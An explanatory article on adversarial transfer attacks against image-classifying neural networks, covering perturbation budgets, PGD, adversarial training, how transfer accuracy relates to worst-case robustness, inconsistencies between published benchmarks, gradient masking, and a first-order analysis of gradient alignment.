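# Do attacks that transfer better between neural networks make target models less robust?

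## Transfer attacks, robustness and what the question asks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that classifies images, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled correctly, and found tiny pixel changes that made it label them all as ostriches.

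They also found that such images often fool networks other than the one used to create them. An attacker can therefore carry out a transfer attack by computing an adversarial example on their own network, the surrogate model, and sending it to a network whose parameters they cannot see, the target model. Researchers have since published more than a hundred transfer attack methods, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared them under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. A basic iterative attack, I-FGSM, computed on a ResNet-50 surrogate, caused errors on 7.5% of images in a target with a quite different design. A newer method, GRA, caused errors on 46.3% with the same surrogate and target.

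Whether the target has become less robust depends on what "robust" means and on what changed between the two measurements.

### The budget and the search

An attacker who could change an image without limit could paint a different object into it, so experiments limit the size of the change, measured in a stated norm. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Most work on transfer uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single pixel value.

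A digital colour image normally stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255 the attacker may raise or lower every one of these numbers by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. A value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. That is very little for one number, but the attacker sets all of them together, and even the small 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, hold 3,072 numbers each. (The fraction comes from rescaling pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. Papers write the same budget as 8, 8/255 or 0.031.)

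On RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, 8/255 is the most commonly reported budget for CIFAR-10. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues against this budget because the benchmark's attacks then change images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. Transfer studies on larger photographs often allow twice as much, 16/255, as in the two figures from Wang and colleagues above.

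To search within the budget, the attacker measures how wrong the network is with the loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. The loss is low when the network gives x the label y with high confidence. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), runs as follows.

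1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values in the valid range.
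5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with $x_t$ for the image after t rounds,

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

where $B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of images within ε of the original and Π is the projection onto it. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs. Climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

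*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. Its CIFAR-10 training used a budget of 8, a step of 2 and 7 rounds. Without a random start, a pixel value of 128 whose gradient stays positive goes to 130, 132, 134 and 136, where the projection holds it. The remaining rounds matter for pixels whose gradient changes sign. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of size ε. I-FGSM is PGD started from the original image.

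PGD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging image. The loss has many peaks inside the budget, and each run climbs only one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of test images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence but not proof, so an image that PGD fails on may still have an adversarial version nearby.

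### Who can see what

The attacker with the most information has the target's parameters and gradients and runs PGD on the target directly, which is called a white-box attack. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes this as the setting for worst-case evaluation. An attacker who sees only the target's outputs can use a query attack, repeatedly sending an image and adjusting it based on the output. Some query attacks need the target's score for each class, while others need only the final label.

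A transfer attack needs neither. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) adopts a strict form, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while computing the attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes a less strict form, in which the attacker uses the target to label training data for the surrogate. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, which is far simpler than a neural network, Papernot and colleagues made classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of their adversarial inputs. They used these queries to build the surrogate, and the attack itself still had to transfer.

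It was a surprise in 2013 that attacks transfer at all, since the exact pattern of harmful pixel changes might have been an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits, one with 100 units in each hidden layer and one with 200. Images that fooled the larger network every time fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in either network. Attacks also transferred between networks trained on disjoint halves of the data. Papernot and colleagues later extended the finding to models that are not neural networks. In their tests, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to fool a logistic regression model. Neural networks were the hardest to fool with images altered to fool a surrogate model, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%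 depending on the surrogate.

Two families of network matter for the rest of the subject. A convolutional neural network (CNN), such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) proposed the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and can combine information from any of them, starting in the first layer. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the internal features of the two and found that their lower layers compute measurably different ones. A perturbation fitted to the local patterns that a CNN uses may therefore have little effect on a ViT.

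Attacks transfer poorly between CNNs and vision transformers (ViTs), and they transfer less well from CNNs to ViTs than the other way. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) attacked a large ViT on CIFAR-10 from a CNN surrogate at a budget of 0.031 and caused errors on 5.7% of images, compared with 42.5% from the ViT to the CNN. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports the same asymmetry and suggests it is partly because ViTs rely less on high-frequency patterns, the fine pixel-level texture of an image.

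The ViT is still not robust. When Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker the ViT's parameters and kept the budget the same, their strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. The 5.7% applies to one pair of networks and one attack, so it would have been a poor guide to what the ViT could withstand.

### Training against the attack

Standard training looks for parameters that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, asks for a small average loss on the worst images within the budget:

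$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here δ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. The inner maximum is an attack, which finds the perturbation that increases the loss most for the current θ. The outer minimum is training, which changes θ to reduce the loss even under this perturbation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images, so the attacks change as the network does.

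If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted perturbation could do much harm, however it was produced. In practice, training falls well short of this. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified only 45.8% of images correctly under their strongest white-box PGD attack. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after standard training.

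### Four claims in one question

"Do attacks that transfer better make target models less robust?" can mean at least four things.

- (a) A better transfer attack lowers the accuracy that an evaluator measures on a fixed target.
- (b) A better transfer attack lowers the target's worst-case robustness.
- (c) A property that makes a network a better surrogate, such as low curvature (roughly, a loss whose slope changes little as the input changes), also makes a network with that property a weaker target, or perhaps a stronger one.
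- (d) Training a network on attacks transferred from other networks hardens it.

They are easy to confuse because ordinary words cover several of them. Awad and colleagues warn that "strengthening the defenses of one model might weaken others against black-box attacks". They measured the accuracy of fixed targets under attacks from different surrogates, which is evidence on (a), but a reader could easily take "weaken" in the sense of (b).

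The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section shows why the difference matters. Mądry and colleagues attacked it from several sources, always with a budget of 8:

| Source of the attack | Accuracy of the same network |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with standard training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on an independently trained copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
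| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

When an attacker who has only the first of the two copies acquires the second, the transfer attack becomes much stronger and measured accuracy falls by almost 22 percentage points, so (a) holds. But the target network's weights have not changed, and the white-box attacker could already reduce its accuracy to 45.8%. Its robustness is therefore unchanged, and (b) fails.

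A better transfer attack does not make the target less robust, because worst-case robust accuracy is defined without reference to any particular attack. It is the share of inputs that the target classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so it depends on the target's weights, the data and the budget. Transfer accuracy is the share that the target classifies correctly under one given attack. Since that attack is one of the permitted perturbations, transfer accuracy can never be lower than worst-case robust accuracy, and a better attack lowers transfer accuracy towards worst-case robust accuracy. A new attack can still change people's estimates of robustness. If every earlier attack had missed a weakness, a new one may reveal that the true figure was already lower than people thought.

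That argument leaves (c) open, because (c) compares different networks. The surrogate and the target play different parts in a transfer attack. Demontis and colleagues tie its success to how steeply the target's loss rises as the input changes, how well the two networks' gradients align, and how much the surrogate's loss landscape varies from one training set to another. A change in training that makes networks better surrogates might make a target easier or harder to attack. A table of attacks on fixed targets cannot show which, because the targets were not changed.

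In (d) the weights do change, so robustness can change too, and how robust the network is afterwards depends on the attacker. It might learn to resist attacks from the surrogates used in training but still be fooled by attacks from an unfamiliar surrogate, or by an attacker who can read its gradients.

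## How transfer and robustness are measured

Transfer accuracy and worst-case robust accuracy can both be written as formulas. Write f for the target, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ for the test images with their correct labels, and $A(x_i)$ for the image that an attack A makes out of $x_i$. If A uses a surrogate, transfer accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

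where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Worst-case robust accuracy has a much more demanding statement in the brackets:

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\in B_\infty(x_i,\varepsilon)\big].$$

Evaluators cannot measure worst-case robust accuracy by trying every permitted image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so the image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a 3,780-digit number. Evaluators instead use attacks to find an upper bound on this accuracy, or proofs to find a lower bound.

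### Bounds from above and below

The upper bound, $\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)\le\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$, holds for any attack A that stays within the budget. Since $A(x_i)$ is in $B_\infty(x_i,\varepsilon)$, every test image that counts toward $\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(f)$ also counts toward $\mathrm{Acc}_A(f)$.

Accuracy under a transfer attack and robust accuracy must be measured with the same test images, norm and budget to be comparable. Because the budgets differ, a network's accuracy under a transfer attack at 16/255 can easily be lower than its robust accuracy at 8/255 without contradiction.

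A better transfer attack tightens this upper bound. Combining attacks also tightens it if the evaluator counts an image as correct only when the target classifies it correctly under every attack, because different attacks fail on different images. AutoAttack, the standard suite, works this way. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It contains two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it worsens the target's scores. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

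RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, but lists a lower figure if someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model. It excludes defences that randomise their predictions or have zero gradients, because AutoAttack can badly overestimate their robustness. For the models it ranks, the AutoAttack figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though usually a much tighter one than a transfer attack gives.

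Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that no permitted perturbation changes the network's correct prediction, so it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One way to prove this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel value may lie anywhere from 120 to 136, the evaluator calculates the smallest and largest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then repeats this for each layer up to the output. If the correct label's lowest possible score is still above every other label's highest possible score, the image is certified. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer because the calculation lets every unit take its worst value at the same time, so many images that are safe are not certified.

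For the same images and budget, then,

$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{worst-case robust}\;\le\;\text{under a suite}\;\le\;\text{under any one attack in it}.$$

### One experiment, six success rates

Papers on transfer attacks usually report an attack success rate instead of transfer accuracy, but they do not all compute it the same way. Suppose the target labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the surrogate also labels 850 of those 900 correctly. On those 850, the attack fools the surrogate on 800, the target on 480, and both on 470. It also fools the target on 20 of the 50 images that only the target labeled correctly.

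The attack has therefore fooled the target on 500 of the 900 images it had labeled correctly. If the attack doesn't accidentally correct any of the other 100, the target now labels 400 of 1,000 images correctly, so transfer accuracy is 40%. "Success" could mean any of the following.

| What the evaluator counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All errors of the target, among all images | 600/1,000 | 60.0% |
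| Both models fooled, among images that fooled the surrogate | 470/800 | 58.8% |
| Target fooled, among images both models had right | 480/850 | 56.5% |
| Target fooled, among images the target had right | 500/900 | 55.6% |
| Both models fooled, among images both had right | 470/850 | 55.3% |
| Both models fooled, among all images | 470/1,000 | 47.0% |

Several of these are in use. The benchmark formula of Wang and colleagues counts every error on an adversarial image, including errors the target would have made anyway, which gives 60%. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept only images that four CNNs all labelled correctly and counted the target's errors on them, which is closest to the formula that gives 56.5%. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) define transfer as both models getting the original right and the adversarial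 version wrong, which happens for 47% of all the images. Two papers could therefore report success rates 13 percentage points apart for the same attack on the same networks.

Suppose a white-box attack also leaves the target with 1% accuracy, so it classifies only 10 of the 1,000 images correctly. A better transfer attack then fools the target on 200 more images than the first transfer attack did, but neither transfer attack fools it on any of those 10.

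| | Old transfer attack | New transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 90% | 90% |
| Transfer accuracy | 40% | 20% |
| Success among images the target had right | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| Accuracy under the white-box attack | 1% | 1% |
| Worst-case robust accuracy | at most 1% | at most 1% |

Transfer accuracy has halved and the target is exactly as robust as before. An evaluator who had run only the transfer attacks would have moved from "at most 40%" to "at most 20%". Both statements are true, and both are a long way from the 1% that the white-box attack had already established. (If the new attack had fooled one of the 10 survivors, the best upper bound would have dropped to 0.9%.)

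The fall from 40% to 20% matters to a company that keeps its network's parameters secret, because its attackers have to use surrogates or queries, and those using surrogates have become more dangerous. Even for such a company, transfer accuracy is an incomplete measure of robustness, because a change that improves resistance to one kind of attack can reduce resistance to the other. Zimmer and Karame found that a lower learning rate in training helped against transfer attacks and a higher one helped against query attacks.

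### Why reported gains are hard to compare

In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) described problems with how earlier work measured transfer and tried to correct them by choosing strong settings for each attack. The two largest attempts to compare attacks under equal conditions came later. Zhao and colleagues tested 23 attacks and 11 defences on 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 photographs, eight standard networks (one of them usually the surrogate) and five defences. Both studies used a budget of 16/255.

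Many attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. More copies generally improve transfer, so a fair comparison gives each attack the same number. DI (2019) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, while VT (2021) adds random noise to it. In attacks on a ResNet-50 from an Inception-v3 surrogate, VT with 20 copies had a success rate of 68.62%, and DI with one copy had 65.38%. When Zhao and colleagues gave DI 20 copies as well, its success rate rose to 76.46%, higher than VT's.

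The number of steps can also bias a comparison. Some attacks use momentum, which carries over part of the gradients from previous steps. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, these attacks peaked within 10 steps and could then get worse, because the image became too closely fitted to the surrogate. Other iterative attacks were still improving at 10 steps, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50. Stopping every attack at 10 steps therefore favours momentum. Wang and colleagues used 10 steps for all untargeted attacks.

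Careful benchmarks can disagree about which attack transfers better. Zhao and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 from ResNet-50 and found that Admix, which blends a little of another image into the input, succeeded on 53.4% of images and DI on 69.8%. Wang and colleagues tested the same pair of architectures and got the opposite order, with 67.7% for Admix and 57.1% for DI. Zhao and colleagues had reduced each attack to its core technique and given both methods five copies and 50 steps, whereas Wang and colleagues ran both with momentum for 10 steps, under settings specific to each attack. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so a claim that either method is better should specify the conditions.

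A new attack looks good if it is compared with weak baselines. TI, which shifts the image instead of resizing it, came out shortly after DI and belongs to the same family, but the original TI paper did not compare the two directly. Zhao and colleagues found TI consistently worse. Wang and colleagues found that some newer attacks that modify the gradient also did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, from 2021, averaged 52.7% success across their 13 networks. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%, about the same as the plain momentum attack from 2018, which averaged 38.3%.

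Some of the progress is real, though. MEF, a recent method in the same family, averaged 77.5% under the same conditions, and OPS, the best attack in the whole benchmark, averaged 91.2%. The averages somewhat overstate how well weak attacks transfer, because they include the surrogate itself, which nearly every attack fools. Without the surrogate, I-FGSM's average falls from 27.7% to 21.7%, while MEF's falls only from 77.5% to 75.7%.

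A ranking of attacks may hold only for the targets tested if those targets are few and resemble the surrogate. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DeCoWA, an attack that warps the image, beat another attack, L2T, by about 3.5 points on each of the three CNN targets that Wang and colleagues tested, but L2T won by 16.7 points on PiT, a vision transformer. Defences can also reverse a ranking. In the same benchmark, the DI attack beat the TI attack on every standard network, but TI succeeded on 32.3% of images and DI on 19.9% against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model.

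Rankings of defences can also depend on the choice of attack. When Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, another defence that cleans the image before classification, attack success rates ranged from 2.0% to 93.3% depending on the attack. They attribute this to NRP's training perturbations, which resemble the smooth patterns that some attacks produce. NRP therefore removes smooth patterns well but does much worse on fine-grained noise.

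At a perturbation budget of 16/255, many attacks come close to 100% success on CNN targets, which makes them hard to tell apart. A smaller budget can also change their order. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CDA, which trains a separate network to produce the perturbation in one pass, fooled Inception-v3 on 97.8% of images at 16/255, compared with 69.8% for DI. At 8/255, CDA fell to 34.4% and DI to 46.4%. Zhao and colleagues describe the results at the two budgets as consistent, which is fair for many of the comparisons but not for this one.

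Attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues found that nearly all 23 attacks altered the image more visibly than plain PGD by most of their five measures of image similarity, and that attacks that train a generating network were among the most visible. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of images also judged the images from these generative attacks to have the lowest visual quality. Some of the gain in transfer therefore comes from altering the image more visibly within the same budget.

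Defended networks often make more errors on unaltered images, and a success rate that includes those errors overstates the attack's effect. Zhao and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 77.8%, so it got 22.2% of images wrong before any attack. They report a success rate of 22.1% for PGD, which means PGD did not raise the error rate. Most of the other attacks scored between 22% and 26%, so they caused few new errors or none. The clear exception was RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate and scored 62.0%.

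Attack scores can mislead when they include errors that a network makes without any attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM scored 39.7% on an adversarially trained network and 36.5% on VGG-16, an ordinary CNN. Most of the 39.7% probably consists of such errors, because the scores of 27 gradient-based attacks on the adversarially trained network all lie between 39.7% and 49.7%, with the weakest attacks bunched at the bottom, while their scores on VGG-16 range from 36.5% to 95.3%. The higher I-FGSM score is therefore not good evidence that adversarial training made the network easier to fool.

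The simplest remedy is to report clean accuracy next to transfer accuracy, or to count only images that the target had right.

**Targeted and untargeted attacks.** An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is much harder across networks. Wang and colleagues tested both forms of BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Against a ViT, the untargeted form succeeded on 54.3% of images and the targeted form on 4.4%, even though the targeted form ran for 300 steps instead of 10. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates were 44.8% and 0.0%. An advantage of measuring targeted success is that ordinary errors hardly inflate the rate, because a network that is already wrong about an image will seldom give the attacker's label.

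Some papers test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file cannot store, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image in a standard format before sending it to the target. The number of images also limits precision. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error with 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points, so a new attack's one-point gain on one target may be due to chance.

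### One image at a time

Transfer accuracy is measured over a batch of images, but someone trying to get past a face-recognition gate has one image and one attempt. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) asked whether such an attacker could predict if the attempt would succeed.

In one experiment, researchers gave the attacker nearly everything except the target's parameters. They trained 101 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images, so the networks differed only in their random starting weights. One network was the surrogate and the other 100 were targets. From each of 100 photographs, the researchers made 100 different adversarial images that fooled the surrogate, and they tried all 10,000 on every target. On average, an adversarial image fooled 36% of the targets. In a similar experiment with simpler networks and handwritten digits,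 the average was 8%.

How many targets an adversarial image fooled depended heavily on the original photograph. The share of targets fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all 10,000 adversarial images, but only 0.19, on average, among those made from the same photograph.

Katzir and Elovici then trained two surrogates that again differed only in their starting weights, and made matching adversarial images on each with identical attack settings. In 80% of cases, the two matching images either both fooled a given target or both failed. This agreement fell to 27% when Katzir and Elovici left out images that had fooled no target. Agreement on a stricter criterion, whether the target gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, fell from 82% to 14%.

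Another experiment used different kinds of model for the surrogate and the targets. Adversarial digits made with a CNN fooled random forests, which are collections of decision trees, 74% of the time on average. But the correlation between how often an image fooled CNNs and how often it fooled random forests was only 0.24, so an attacker who tested images on CNNs first would have learned little about which ones to use against the forests.

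Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is "practically impossible" to predict whether a particular image will transfer, and that transfer attacks are of little use to attackers who must not fail. Their experiments support a weaker claim. The attack they used, HopSkipJump, leaves its images very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, the border between regions of images that get different labels. The surrogate only just mislabels such an image, and a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will label it correctly. An attack designed for transfer might well be more predictable. The 27% is also a harsh measure, since it excludes images that an attacker could have correctly predicted would fail. And since some photographs are much more vulnerable than others, an attacker who can choose the photograph could train several networks and pick a photograph for which the attack works on most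 of them.

A transfer accuracy of 40% means that the target model misclassifies 60% of the images overall, but the chance of misclassification can vary from image to image. This variation matters to an attacker with only one attempt, though it may not matter to one who can send thousands of images.

### When the transfer attack wins

An attacker with full access to the target can do everything a transfer attacker can, including computing the perturbation on a surrogate, so the best white-box attack must be at least as damaging as any transfer attack with the same budget. If PGD on the target leaves 60% accuracy and a transfer attack leaves 40%, PGD missed adversarial versions of at least 200 in every 1,000 images. The true robust accuracy is at most 40%, so the PGD result overestimates it.

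A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence prevents an attack from getting useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial images. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the network sees it. A tiny change to the image then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But a change of 8 can push many pixel values across a rounding threshold, which changes their rounded values by 32. The attacker can find a harmful combination of such changes on a surrogate that does no rounding, and it may well work on the target. A defence can also mask its gradients by randomising its output, or by making the network so confident that the loss is almost flat around each image.

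Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this a standard diagnosis in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They list several warning signs besides a transfer or query attack that beats a white-box attack:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient-based attack finds none;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.

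*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed robustness to white-box attacks, and concluded that seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore advises anyone proposing a defence to try a transfer attack on it, even if it is meant to withstand a white-box attacker.

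The test can reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out. If the white-box attack beats the transfer attack, the defence may still be masking its gradients, because both attacks may be weak. The test also requires equal budgets, which complicates Zhao and colleagues' most striking defence result. DiffPure's inventors had reported better white-box robustness than adversarial training achieves. Zhao and colleagues fooled it on 62.0% of images with CDA and 69.4% with RFA, although it got only 8.3% of the unaltered images wrong, and they concluded that it gives "a false sense of security". Their transfer attacks had a budget of 16/255, which is large for a white-box test. The result shows that DiffPure is vulnerable at that budget, but it doesn't prove that the earlier white-box attacks failed unless those attacks had the same budget.

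## What decides whether an attack carries over

A transfer attack works only if the pixel changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. Demontis and colleagues expressed this as a formula by treating both losses as linear near the original image. The approximation is reasonable when the perturbation is small or the loss has little curvature.

### One step, to first order

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the same image x. The perturbation δ has Euclidean ($\ell_2$) length at most ε.

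1. The attacker looks for the δ that raises the surrogate's loss most. For a linear loss the rise is $\delta^\top g_s$, which is largest when δ points along $g_s$ at full length, so $\delta=\varepsilon\, g_s/\|g_s\|_2$.
2. The attacker sends x + δ to the target, whose loss rises by about $\delta^\top g_t$.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

$$\Delta L_t\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2}=\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,a,\qquad a=\frac{g_s^\top g_t}{\|g_s\|_2\,\|g_t\|_2}.$$

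Here $a$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the attacker's step lowers the target's loss. The surrogate's gradient norm doesn't affect the result because the attacker always takes a step of length $\varepsilon$. A white-box attacker has an alignment of 1 and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$, so alignment is the fraction of the white-box rise that a transfer attack achieves.

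Take a budget of 0.5, a target gradient norm of 4 and an alignment of 0.2.

| | Rise from the transfer attack | Rise from the white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Better surrogate, alignment 0.35 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Target's gradient norm halved, alignment 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Whether a rise in the loss causes an error depends on where the loss started. Suppose there are two classes and the loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The loss starts at 0.1, a probability of about 90%, and the network errs once the loss passes 0.69, when the probability falls below 50%. The first transfer attack raises the loss to 0.5 and fails. The attack from the better surrogate raises it to 0.8 and succeeds, but the target is the same in both cases, and the white-box attack would raise its loss to 2.1 in either. Changing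 the target by halving its gradient norm limits the first transfer attack to 0.3 and the white-box attack to 1.1, which is still enough to fool the network.

An alignment of 0.2 is well above chance. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, equally likely to be positive or negative. Such weak alignment fits the failure of random noise in the first transfer experiments. Zimmer and Karame compared the gradients of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks on 10,000 test images and found a median alignment of about 0.25 at the higher learning rates they tried and close to 0 at the lowest.

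Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best step is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, as in FGSM. The white-box rise is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of $g_t$. A transfer attack raises the target's loss through each pixel value where the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it through the others. If the signs agree on entries that make up 60% of the sum, the attack achieves 60% minus 40%, or 20%, of the white-box rise.

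### The target's curvature

A second-order approximation adds a term for the way the target's gradient changes along the step:

$$\Delta L_t\approx\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,a+\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\,u^\top H_t\,u,\qquad u=\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|_2}.$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian of the target's loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the image. $u^\top H_t u$ is the target's curvature in the direction of the attacker's step. If that curvature is 2 in the starting case, it adds 0.25 and the loss rises by 0.65 instead of 0.4. If it is −2, the loss rises by only 0.15. Input curvature, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is the most that $u^\top H_t u$ can be. High input curvature allows a large extra rise but does not guarantee one, because the attacker's step may point in a direction where the loss curves little or bends downwards.

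The second-order term grows with the square of the budget ε. With a curvature of 2, it adds 0.01 to a first-order rise of 0.08 when ε is 0.1, but it adds 1.0 to a rise of 0.8 when ε is 1. So the linear formula can be accurate at a small budget and badly wrong at a large one.

Neither formula includes the surrogate's curvature, because a single step uses the surrogate's gradient at only one point. Curvature matters in attacks with many steps, because the surrogate's gradient changes direction as the image changes, and each step follows the current gradient. If the surrogate's loss is very irregular, the attack may end at a peak that the target's loss does not have.

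### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The first-order formula contains the size of the target's gradient and the alignment, but not the variability of the surrogate's loss landscape, to which Demontis and colleagues also tie transfer. They define this variability as the variance of the loss at a given point over surrogates trained on different samples of data,

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[L_s(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L_s(x,y)\big]^2.$$

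The case for including the variability of the surrogate's loss as a factor is informal. If the peaks of that loss move whenever the surrogate is retrained on fresh data, the target's peaks are probably in different places too.

The main experiment used classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. The researchers trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 others, and the attacker made no queries. They attacked 1,000 test images with $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 5, on pixel values between 0 and 1, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data. They tested six kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, random forests and a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Each kind had a high-complexity and a low-complexity version with similar accuracy on unaltered images. For the neural network, the low-complexity version added weight decay,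 a training penalty on large weights.

**Gradient size.** In all five kinds of classifier that have gradients, the low-complexity version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. All p-values were below 0.01, which with ten repetitions means the low-complexity version did better every time. The comparison only works between versions of the same kind of classifier. High-complexity logistic regression had the largest gradients of any model but was not the most vulnerable.

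**Variability.** Low-complexity surrogates had less variable losses, and their attacks transferred better on average, again with p-values below 0.01 for all five kinds. These attacks transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data.

When the gradients of a surrogate and a target were better aligned, the perturbations computed on the two models were more similar. The transfer attack also caused a larger share of the errors that a white-box attack caused, as the formula predicts. Both correlations were statistically significant.

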